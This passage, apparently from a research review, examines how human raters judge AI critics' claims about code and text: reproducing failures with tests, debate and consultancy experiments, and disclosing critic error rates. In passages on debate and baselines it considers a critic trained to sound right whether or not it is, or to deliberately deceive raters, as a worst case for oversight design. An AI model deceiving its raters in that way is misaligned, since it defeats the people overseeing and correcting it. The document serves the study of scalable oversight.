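In the running example, the critic says that the summing function adds one number too many, which would make it return 10 for n = 3 instead of 6. To meet the rule, the critic has to submit a test such as `assert total(3) == 6`. The software runs the test, which passes because the function returns 6, and drops the claim.

Suppose the critic wrongly reads "from 1 to n" as leaving out n, and submits `assert total(3) == 3`. The function returns 6, so the test fails, and the rater sees a false claim along with a real test failure. To reject the claim, the rater has to notice that 1 + 2 + 3 is 6. That is easy here, but would be much harder if the expected value came from a tax rule or an unfamiliar file format.

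A third test might call the function with n = −5 and require an error. The function returns 0, so the test fails. This is a real flaw if the user asked for an error on negative numbers, but if the user never mentioned them, the critic may have invented the requirement. The test fails either way, so the rater has to check the request.

A reproduced failure proves how a program behaves on one input, but not that the behaviour is unwanted or whether the program has other flaws. Crashes need the least interpretation, because users rarely want them, but they are a minority of the failures that AI critics report. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes 180 bugs that an AI agent found by writing tests. Only 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the 180 as new bugs and had rejected or not yet answered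 another 71. The remaining 44 were duplicates of earlier reports.

### How often failing tests mislead

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent based on Anthropic's Claude look for bugs in 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, worked out rules the code should obey, and wrote tests that tried many inputs to find violations. It was instructed to consider whether a failing test was itself at fault before reporting a bug.

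The agent produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers set aside the lowest-scoring fifth and reviewed a random sample of 50 from the rest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 44% to be false alarms, even though the agent had run its tests and reconsidered the failures. They considered 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. The reviewers often disagreed before discussing the cases, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A stricter scoring scheme worked better, and 18 of the 21 reports that received full marks were valid.

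One of the false alarms concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent's test required the date to be a Sunday, and it did fail for some years, because the function was using the older Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, though confusing.

Newer agents make fewer false claims. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had ten models search 20 code repositories for bugs, then had a panel of AI judges check 100 findings from each of nine models. The judges had to demonstrate each bug on an input that a real user might supply. They confirmed about 85% of the findings overall, but only 64–73% for three of the models. Some cases remain hard to judge. When the researchers graded 180 findings by hand, either they or the panel found 49 inconclusive. They agreed with the panel on 93% of the other 131.

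A critic can also learn to write better tests. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a model descriptions of known bugs along with the faulty code, and accepted a test only if it failed on that code. They then ran the test on the corrected code, where a good test should pass. The model produced a test that met both conditions for 22.2% of the bugs before training and 62.2% after. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model, did so for 87.8%.

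Tao and colleagues also showed that a bad test can mislead a reader, in this case another model repairing the code. It fixed 61.2% of the bugs without any tests, 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6-sol, and only 57.3% with tests from the untrained critic, even though the repair model could submit its work while a test still failed.

Researchers have tried several ways to catch tests with wrong expectations. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a system that accepts a failing test only after comparing the bug report, the test and the result of running it. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' comments into tests that must fail on the original code and pass on the corrected code.

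A rater usually has no corrected version to compare with, but the critic can propose one. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models judging code without running it often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when they also had to explain and fix the fault. They therefore propose running both the original program and the model's fix against tests based on the task's requirements. In the running example, the critic's fix stops the range at n, so the function would return 3 for n = 3 and fail a test that the original passes.

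The tests need to come from a different source than the fix. Suppose a function should add the integers from 1 to n, and a critic mistakenly claims that it should leave out n. For n = 3, the critic could write both a test that expects 3 and a fix that returns 3. The test would fail before the fix and pass after it, even though the critic is wrong. For this reason, Tao and colleagues had different agents write the tests and the fixes, though they note that two agents can still misread a request in the same way.

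Critics may benefit from running code even when nobody requires a failing test. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes automated code review as a check on AI-written code that people no longer have time to review thoroughly. According to a summary by ZenML, a company that makes machine-learning tools, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole repository and run the code.

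### Who does the checking

Open-source maintainers have received many AI-written claims, some with working proof and some without. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, began paying for reports of security vulnerabilities in 2019. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, as invented AI reports increased. ITPro reported that curl received seven reports within sixteen hours in January 2026. None described a vulnerability, but some described real bugs, and Stenberg said that dealing with the reports took "a good while". The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month.

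The invented reports largely stopped in the spring. *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's posts, says the share of reports that are confirmed has returned to about 15–16%. Stenberg says reports now often include a good reproducer, a script that triggers the problem, and an AI can write one in a prompt or two. Better models and the end of the rewards probably helped too, so it's unclear from curl's experience how much difference the reproducers made.

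The maintainers' workload increased. By May, the project was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his days verifying claims, judging their importance and writing fixes. In July, the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month.

In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on the same blog:

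| Maintainers' verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but overstated its severity in 36 of those, partly because curl had raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. One claim was completely wrong. It had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

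Maintainers have already decided not to treat many reproducible failures as security problems. curl's disclosure policy excludes small memory leaks, most crashes caused by a malicious server, and failures that occur only when an application uses curl in undocumented ways. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that his team accepted one after several hours of checking. Three of the other four described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the last was an ordinary bug.

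Paina and colleagues found a similar gap between real bugs and bugs that maintainers act on. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. The researchers estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid findings would still be unfixed after a decade.

Requiring a reproducer moves only part of the work to the critic. Stenberg's *Do excellent vulnerability reports* explains that maintainers need a reproducer anyway, so a reporter who leaves it out passes that work on to them. But maintainers still have to decide whether the behaviour matters. Maaz and colleagues put the cost of their agent at $5.56 per report, or $9.93 per valid bug, excluding the time people spent reviewing the reports.

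Security competitions can avoid most of this judgment. In a capture-the-flag contest, an entrant proves a successful attack by retrieving a hidden piece of text, which a computer can check. The organisers do the work in advance, because each new task needs its own challenge and environment, as Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *WitnessGym*. Developers do the same when they write tests for a programming task before any model attempts it. Raters then don't have to decide whether an expected result is right.

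### What is known about raters

No controlled study has measured whether raters anchor less on a critic that must reproduce the failures it reports. Researchers have measured how good the tests are and how a repair model responds to them. The curl project's experience has no comparison group.

Requiring critiques to reproduce the failure should help with claims that a test can refute, including some of the bugs that CriticGPT invented. Its effect on the false claims that survive is less clear. A rater who doesn't check the test's expected value may find a failing test more convincing than the same claim in words, much as irrelevant citations raised trust in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

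Researchers could test how a faulty reproduction affects raters by having three groups evaluate correct programs. One group would see a false critique, another would see the same critique with a failing test whose expected value is wrong, and a third would see no critique. The experiment would also need flawed programs with valid tests, to check that raters weren't simply learning to ignore failures.

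### Flaws that the rule hides

Some real flaws are hard to reproduce. Qi and colleagues planted 1,300 bugs in six Java projects, told coding agents the type and location of each one, and gave them up to three attempts to write a test that exposed it. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 was the most successful, exposing 68.9% of the bugs, and the least successful agent was 50 percentage points behind. The agents did worse when the bug lay deeper in a chain of function calls. If a critic with the best agent's skill had located every bug correctly, a rule requiring reproduction would still have hidden almost a third of them from the rater. Newer models would probably lose fewer, but performance also depends on the programming language. Tao and colleagues trained their test writer only on Python, and its success rate was 62.2% on Python, 26.1% on C and 2.4% on Java.

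Losing true claims can cancel out the benefit of removing false ones. Suppose a critic makes one claim about each of 60 programs, and 40 of the claims are true while the other 20 allege flaws in sound programs. Raters accept all the true claims and half of the false ones, so they get 10 verdicts wrong. Now suppose the critic has to reproduce each failure, and 28 true claims and 4 false ones survive. The critic's precision rises from 67% to 88%. Raters believe 2 of the 4 false claims, but they now have to find the other 12 flaws without help. If they miss 8 of those, they again get 10 verdicts wrong, with 8 omission errors in place of 8 commission errors.

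Other flaws can't be reproduced by running a program. Most of the critiques that Saunders and colleagues' model wrote about summaries said that the summary had omitted something. In one example, a summary of a story's setting doesn't mention that the story takes place in a video game. A test could catch that omission only if someone first decided that the summary should mention it, and that is the judgment the rater has to make. The same is true of a rude tone, a confusing explanation, or code that works but is hard for a colleague to follow. If a developer required a reproduced failure for every claim, raters would get no help with any of these flaws.

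A more practical rule would depend on the type of claim. A critic that says a program returns the wrong result would have to submit a failing test, while one that objects to tone or an omission would quote the passage and the relevant part of the request. If the critic can't reproduce a suspected bug, the software could withhold the claim until the rater has recorded a score, then show it with a note that no test supports it. The claim couldn't influence the first score, and the rater could still catch the bug.

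## Showing raters competing critiques

When no test can settle a critic's claim, the rater can judge it only from the critique and their own reading of the output. A developer can add a second model that disputes the claim or argues for the opposite verdict, so the rater sees both sides before deciding.

### Four designs

| Design | What the rater reads | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Two critics | Two separate critiques of the same output | One critic claims that the range runs one number too far, and the other mentions only the missing documentation |
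| Critic and defender | A critique and a reply from a model that defends the output | The defender replies that `range` leaves out its end point, so the function returns 6 for n = 3 |
| Arguments for two rival answers | One independent argument for each verdict | One model argues that the function is correct and another that it is flawed, and neither replies to the other |
| Debate | The same two arguments, then several rounds of rebuttals | The model arguing "flawed" has to answer the point about the end point or drop its claim |

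Two critics are most useful when they make different mistakes. Suppose each critic finds a given flaw 60% of the time and makes a false claim about 20% of sound programs. If their mistakes are independent, at least one critic finds the flaw 84% of the time, but at least one also makes a false claim about 36% of sound programs. If the rater acts only when both critics object, the figures drop to 36% and 4%. If the critics are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the figures stay at 60% and 20%, so the second critique doesn't help the rater.

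When only one critic complains about the range, the rater can't tell whether the other checked it and found it correct or never looked at it. A defender has to answer the claim, which gives the rater something to check. But a defender will also dispute true claims, such as by arguing that 0 is a sensible result for negative numbers even though the user asked for an error. A defender can't help with a flaw the critic never raised, either. In a debate, the model arguing "flawed" can bring up any flaw it finds.

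### Why a contested claim may be easier to judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their main assumption is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The false range claim fits this assumption well, because the reply takes one sentence and the rater can confirm it by running the function. Training models to win debates should also discourage them from making false claims, because an opponent can expose those claims.

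Showing raters competing critiques works only if the opposing model knows why the mistaken critic's claim is false. A developer can make two copies of a model disagree by assigning them opposite sides, but a model that wrongly believes `range` includes its end point can't correct a critic that makes the same mistake. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite a study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

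True arguments also have to be more persuasive than false ones, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models argued for true or false answers. When people were unsure of the answer, as raters who need a critic's help often are, true and false arguments were equally persuasive. False arguments were less successful with people who were already confident in the truth, but people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. True arguments also had a smaller advantage when models did the persuading than when people did. Each person heard from only one persuader, so an opponent might have restored some of that advantage.

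A rater shown the better argument still has to recognise it. That is easy with the summing function, but a rater who doesn't know an encryption library may see only two confident, contradictory claims about it.

### Early experiments with short stories

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from showing them opposing arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for one of two answers to questions about them. Each argument came with one to three quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers picked an answer, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Workers who had only the story did worst. Adding the quotations helped, but adding the arguments as well did not.

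The median worker took 57 seconds with arguments and quotations, 54 seconds with quotations but no arguments, and 69 seconds with only the story. Two arguments of up to 500 characters each should take more than three extra seconds to read, so many workers probably skimmed or skipped them. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other, so they added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They selected the better 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. With the arguments and rebuttals, the judges were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. Without them, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not significant.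 In the pilot, these judges took a median of 73 seconds on the first round and 56 seconds on the second, or about two minutes for both.

In both experiments, judges could look at the story, so time spent on arguments left less time to read it. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to act as debaters and judges, and let only the debaters read the story. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed as genuine. Each round, the judge could ask questions, then either continue or stop and give a final probability for each answer. In the consultancy condition, one expert argued for a randomly assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and had twice as much space per round as each debater.

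Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues did not fully randomise the comparison, because they added consultancy in June, four months after the debates began, but their additional checks supported the result.

Judges also gave better probabilities in debates. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Even without the penalty for extra rounds, judges in consultancies scored about the same as if they had always said 50%, because their confident mistakes offset their frequent correct answers.

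Debates also took fewer rounds than consultancies, 2.7 compared with 4.0, which is the basis for Michael and colleagues' report that debates were 68% as long. But debaters together wrote about 1,320 characters a round and consultants about 1,000, so a judge read roughly 3,600 characters from the experts in a debate and 4,000 in a consultancy, or about 11% less in a debate.

Judges' mistakes had different causes in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. After debate, the honest debater had not used important evidence well in 46% of the wrong verdicts, and the judge had overlooked a clear argument in 38%. In about a third, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before the debaters could respond. Developers could prevent some of these errors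 by requiring another round in both situations.

### Stronger advisers

When GPT-4 played the experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 reused its quotations and often failed to answer its opponent's points. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

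As the experts improved from GPT-4 to skilled people, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues see this as a reason to expect debate to become more useful. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Recchia and colleagues summarise that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Carro and colleagues report that optimising the debaters to be persuasive made the judges more accurate.

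The experiments on one-sided persuasion, by contrast, suggest that truth's advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. Both findings can be true if an honest opponent gains as much from better skills as a dishonest one. This is more likely when debaters can quote from a text, as in the story experiments. A debater can expose a lie about a story by quoting the relevant sentence, but there may be no such sentence when the dispute is about whether an explanation is confusing.

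### When the judge can see the same evidence

Judges may also benefit less from debate when they have the same information as the debaters. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with weak language models as judges. According to Carro and colleagues, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no extra information. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

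A rater usually has the user's request and the whole output, so these results may be a better guide than the story experiments. But a two-thousand-line code change is more like the hidden story in those experiments, because nobody can read all of it in the time available.

Si and colleagues tested opposing arguments in a fact-checking study with 16 people in each group. Each person judged 20 claims about facts in Wikipedia. One group saw ChatGPT's explanation of why each claim was true or false. Another saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. A third group read passages from Wikipedia. ChatGPT's single explanations were correct about whether the claim was true for 78% of the claims.

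| What people saw | ChatGPT's single explanation right | ChatGPT's single explanation wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |

The 69% is a weighted average of the other two figures in its row. Opposing explanations removed the harm of a wrong explanation, but also half the benefit of a right one. They beat a single explanation only if ChatGPT is wrong more than 40% of the time (14 / 35). Passages were about as good as opposing explanations when ChatGPT was wrong and 6 points better when it was right, though neither difference was significant.

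People had trouble choosing between the two explanations because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for false claims. For the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, the explanation in favour repeated that rank and the one against put him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and some people believed the wrong one. A quotation from the article would have shown them which was right.

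In their written reasons, people most often said they had compared the strength of the two explanations (42%). In another 27% of cases, both explanations pointed to the same answer, sometimes because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was assigned. This helped people find the right answer, but a critic better at arguing for falsehoods would not provide this clue.

In Jain and colleagues' study, some raters saw a case for each verdict. Compared with raters who had no help, they were not significantly less accurate when the assistant was wrong, nor significantly more accurate when it was right. Showing both cases avoided the over-reliance caused by showing reasoning for a single verdict, but it did not make raters more accurate.

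In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions. Those who read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only questioned the model, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's own answer. On average, someone who started at even odds would have ended up about 74% confident in that answer after reading the arguments and 83% confident without them.

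The gain came mostly from questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and the effect might not replicate. People who read the arguments chose the right answer slightly more often but gave less accurate probabilities. People spent about seven minutes on each question, which works out to a little over six correct answers an hour.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

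Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments in 2026, with 507 people in all. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life, exascale computing and the history of supersonic flight. Each question offered one true and one false statement. One question paired the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s with the false statement that the government funded research on them and gave up.

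People first picked a statement and gave their confidence. In the debate condition, 92 people then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and answered again. In the consultancy condition, 80 people questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement, which was equally likely to be true or false.

| | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
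|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 57 → 73 |

About the same share of people in each group corrected a mistake, but few people who read a debate gave up a right answer, while more than a fifth of those who talked to a consultant did. The debate protected people's correct judgments while leaving them open to correction, which is what one would hope for from a defender. The consultants also raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate.

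Some of the gain may come from the debate group starting below chance, which left it more room to improve. After the sessions, it scored 8.9 points higher than the consultancy group, but that gap could easily be due to chance with groups of this size. Judges who read debates were still wrong on 42% of the questions.

Asking a language model would have been far more accurate, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each got about 85% of the questions right before reading any debate. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics to simulate a future in which AI systems know more than any available judge, so the result is better evidence that debate can correct people's beliefs than that it produces good labels today.

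AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not significant. Accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, but not so much more capable that the judge can't evaluate their arguments. A developer who wants to replace raters with a cheap model therefore can't assume that debate will help the model as it helped people.

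In another experiment, groups of AI judges discussed each debate after researchers prompted some of them to hold false beliefs. In groups of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. This is some evidence that critics from different developers would correct each other better than copies of one critic would, although the mixed groups also had more varied personas.

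### Showing the model's two likeliest answers

A developer can also show raters alternatives without making anyone argue for an assigned side. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to a question, with a short explanation of each. The questions were the ones on which the model was least confident, and covered subjects such as graduate-level science, long stories and signs of deception in AI transcripts.

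On the 122 questions in the main analysis, individual raters were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with the two answers. GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7%. Raters improved by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right, from 43.5% to 60.9%, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not significant. About two-thirds of the overall gain therefore came from raters accepting right answers.

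Raters adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy didn't fall on the questions the model got wrong, but it had little room to fall, because without help they got fewer than one in five of these right. Shi and colleagues' raters chose among three answers from Sonnet and were much more accurate on their own. They did worse with suggestions when Sonnet was wrong.

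Raters who see two answers can also anchor on the first. When raters failed to use a correct suggestion, it was often the second one on the screen, and Xu and colleagues suspect anchoring was the reason. Randomising the order would not stop this, but it would keep the model's top-ranked answer from always benefiting.

The gain nearly disappeared when the researchers combined ratings by majority vote, with accuracy at 35.2% without help and 38.5% with the two answers. Voting improved the unassisted raters' accuracy by almost 7 points but barely changed the assisted raters', which suggests that seeing the answers led raters to make the same mistakes as one another.

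### How the baseline decides the verdict

These experiments disagree partly because they compare competing arguments with a single adviser that is wrong half the time in some and usually right in others.

| Experiment | Single adviser's error rate | Competing arguments or answers | Single adviser | Always accepting the adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 50% | 84% | 74% | 50% |
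| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 50% | 57.6% | 48.8% | 50% |
| Si and colleagues | 22% | about 69% | 74% | 78% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 25% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Xu and colleagues | 62% | 38.3% | not tested | 37.7% |

Showing raters competing arguments clearly beat deferring to the adviser only in the two experiments where the researchers made the adviser wrong half the time. Where the adviser chose its own answer, deferring was about as accurate or more accurate.

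Michael and colleagues' results show how the error rate affects the comparison. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer. The overall figure was 74%, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one. If the consultant is right on a share p of questions, then:

accuracy with a consultant = 88p + 60(1 − p)

Consultancy would match debate's 84% if the adviser were right about 86% of the time (p = 24/28), and would beat it if the adviser were right more often. Always deferring to the adviser would beat debate once the adviser was right more than 84% of the time. The calculation assumes that judges would be equally persuadable however often the adviser was wrong. In practice, they would probably trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right, which would help them when it was right and hurt them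 when it was wrong.

The right baseline depends on which kind of error the developer is worried about. Michael and colleagues made their consultant wrong half the time to represent a worst case, in which training has taught a model to sound right whether or not it is. This comparison is reasonable if the developer worries that a critic might deliberately deceive raters, in which case the critic's past accuracy offers little reassurance. A developer who expects honest mistakes should compare competing critiques with a consultant that is wrong as often as the critic actually is, and with accepting all the critic's verdicts.

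### The cost of reading both sides

Raters need time to read a second argument even when it doesn't change their judgment. A full debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment ran up to 600 words, or about two and a half minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. Xu and colleagues' raters averaged about three minutes per question without help, so reading a debate that long could nearly double their time.

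For long tasks, the extra reading matters less, but the gain in accuracy may still not make up for it. Suppose a rater takes 11 minutes to judge a program and read a critique, and a defender's reply takes one more minute to read. Suppose also that the reply raises accuracy as much as the stricter protocol did in the earlier invented case, from 83.2% to 86.0% with a critic that is wrong 20% of the time. Correct labels per rater-hour would still fall from 4.5 to 4.3. The rate would rise only if the reply took less than about 22 seconds to read.

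A developer could give raters less to read by asking the defender to reply only to claims that would change the verdict. In the running example, the defender would answer the claim about the range in one sentence and ignore the complaint about documentation. The reply could also include a line of code that runs the function for n = 3, so the rater wouldn't have to decide which model sounds more convincing.

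## Telling raters how often the critic is wrong

When a rater can't test a claim and can't tell which side of an argument is right, they have to go by how reliable the critic usually is. The developer can measure that reliability and disclose it.

### Four things to disclose

| What the developer discloses | What it tells the rater | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | How often the critic's verdict is right, whether it flags an output or passes it | "Right on 74 of the last 100 programs" |
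| Critic precision | How often a claimed flaw is real | "18 of its last 42 flags were real" |
| Error rates by type of claim | How often this sort of claim is real | "6 of its last 24 off-by-one claims were real" |
| Confidence in this claim | How sure the critic is this time | "60% sure" |

A critic's accuracy and precision can differ widely. Suppose 20% of outputs are flawed, and a critic flags 90% of the flawed ones and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 outputs, it correctly flags 18 of the 20 flawed ones and wrongly flags 24 of the 80 sound ones. It is right about those 18 and the 56 sound outputs it doesn't flag, so its accuracy is 74%. But only 18 of its 42 flags are correct, so its precision is 43%.

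A rater who accepts flags because the critic is "74% accurate" will be wrong about most of them. A rater who passed every output unread would be right 80% of the time, more often than the critic. The critic is still useful for deciding where to look, because a flagged output has a 43% chance of being flawed and an unflagged one only about 3%.

Telling raters that the critic "catches 90% of flaws" would be worse, because the statement is true but easy to mistake for precision. Von Felten and colleagues describe the same confusion in medicine. If a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women, and 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of positive results are real. Many people, including physicians, give the detection rate when asked for that figure. Counts such as "18 of 42" reduce this error and spare the rater the calculation.

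Precision can hide large differences between types of claim. Suppose 24 of the 42 flags are off-by-one claims, of which 6 are real, and the other 18 are about missing error handling, of which 12 are real. The critic is then right 25% of the time on off-by-one claims, such as the false one about the range in the summing function, and 67% of the time on error-handling claims, such as the true one about negative numbers. A rater who knows only the 43% figure has no reason to treat the two claims differently. Breaking precision down by type takes a lot of data, though. With 12 real flaws out of 18 flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 84%.

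### Trusting the critic the right amount

The argument for disclosure is that raters who can't check a critic's claim need to know how often the critic is wrong to decide whether to defer to it. Suppose a rater judges 80% of flawed programs and 80% of sound programs correctly, and the rater's errors are independent of the critic's. The rater passes a program and the critic flags it. With the critic described above, the program has only a 16% chance of being flawed, so the rater should keep the original verdict. If the critic instead flagged only 2% of sound programs, the chance would be 74%, and the rater should switch.

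The objection is that a critic's good record makes it reasonable for raters to stop checking its flags. The better critic has 92% precision, so a rater who accepts all its flags will seldom be wrong about them. But out of 1,000 outputs, it will flag 16 sound ones. Every rater who defers will mark the same 16 as flawed, so a majority vote won't remove these errors.

Some evidence suggests that people defer more to a system's mistakes when the system is more accurate overall. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were 3%, 76% and 97% accurate. It measured trust by how far people's answers moved towards the classifier's and away from the truth. Each classifier shifted people's answers at least as much as any less accurate one did.

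Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of lost performance, reliance loss and discrimination loss. Knowing the critic's overall accuracy or precision can reduce reliance loss by helping a rater follow the critic about as often as they should. It doesn't reduce discrimination loss, because it can't show which claims are wrong. Error rates by type and confidence scores could reduce both if they are accurate. For claims that a rater can check quickly, checking is better than relying on any of these statistics.

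Recchia and colleagues worried that knowing a model is usually right could bias people enough to weaken their oversight. They told participants that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and in their preliminary experiment they also tested whether participants had understood this. After talking to the model, participants went from about 53% to about 81% confident in its original answer. That answer was right 75% of the time, so they ended up slightly too trusting, on average. Everyone got the same description, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift the description caused. An exact figure might have given participants a reason to stop at 75% confidence.

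### Experiments on stated accuracy

People respond to a stated accuracy, but not in proportion to it. In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach tested this with people who predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. According to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), participants reported more trust in models with a high stated accuracy, but the effect shrank when they saw the model do worse in practice. So raters who can see the critic's mistakes may partly discount an exaggerated accuracy figure.

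*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that stating a model's accuracy can raise trust in it even when the stated accuracy is no better than chance. Participants used the model's predictions to help spot deceptive texts, and the researchers told them it was 87%, 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Trust fell only slightly as the figure dropped, and even at 50% it was higher than when participants saw no figure. This extra trust almost disappeared when the researchers explained the 50% as a frequency. Participants may have taken any number as a sign that someone had tested the model. If raters react the same way, disclosing a critic's poor record as a bare percentage could make them trust it more.

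The effect doesn't always appear. In an experiment in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which also dealt with deception, guidelines combined with a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly raise trust. More generally, attempts to improve people's reliance on AI have had mixed results. In Raees and Papangelis's review, they helped in seven experiments, did harm in five, and had no explicit effect in six.

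von Felten and colleagues' experiment suggests that the pattern of a system's mistakes can matter more than their number. Their participants diagnosed 120 imaginary patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two AI models. The researchers selected cases so that each model was right on exactly 30 of the 60 that participants saw. One model had learned from balanced data. The other had learned mostly from dengue cases and diagnosed dengue far too often.

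| | Balanced model | Model biased towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The two models had the same overall accuracy, so disclosing it would not have distinguished them, yet participants used them very differently. With the biased model, they resisted more wrong advice but also rejected nearly all the right advice that could have helped them. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people who notice a systematic error may stop relying on the AI altogether. If a critic kept making false off-by-one claims, raters would then also ignore its good claims about error handling. Giving raters error rates for each type of claim might prevent this by showing them which claims to doubt.

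Another explanation is that participants were using the information they had. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, which is a good reason to doubt a dengue diagnosis. But the researchers had generated equal numbers of cases of all three diseases, so dengue was common in the experiment. Some of the apparent under-reliance may therefore have been sensible reasoning from a misleading description. A developer who tells raters how often outputs are flawed needs to make sure the figure matches the outputs those raters will see.

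### Confidence in a single claim

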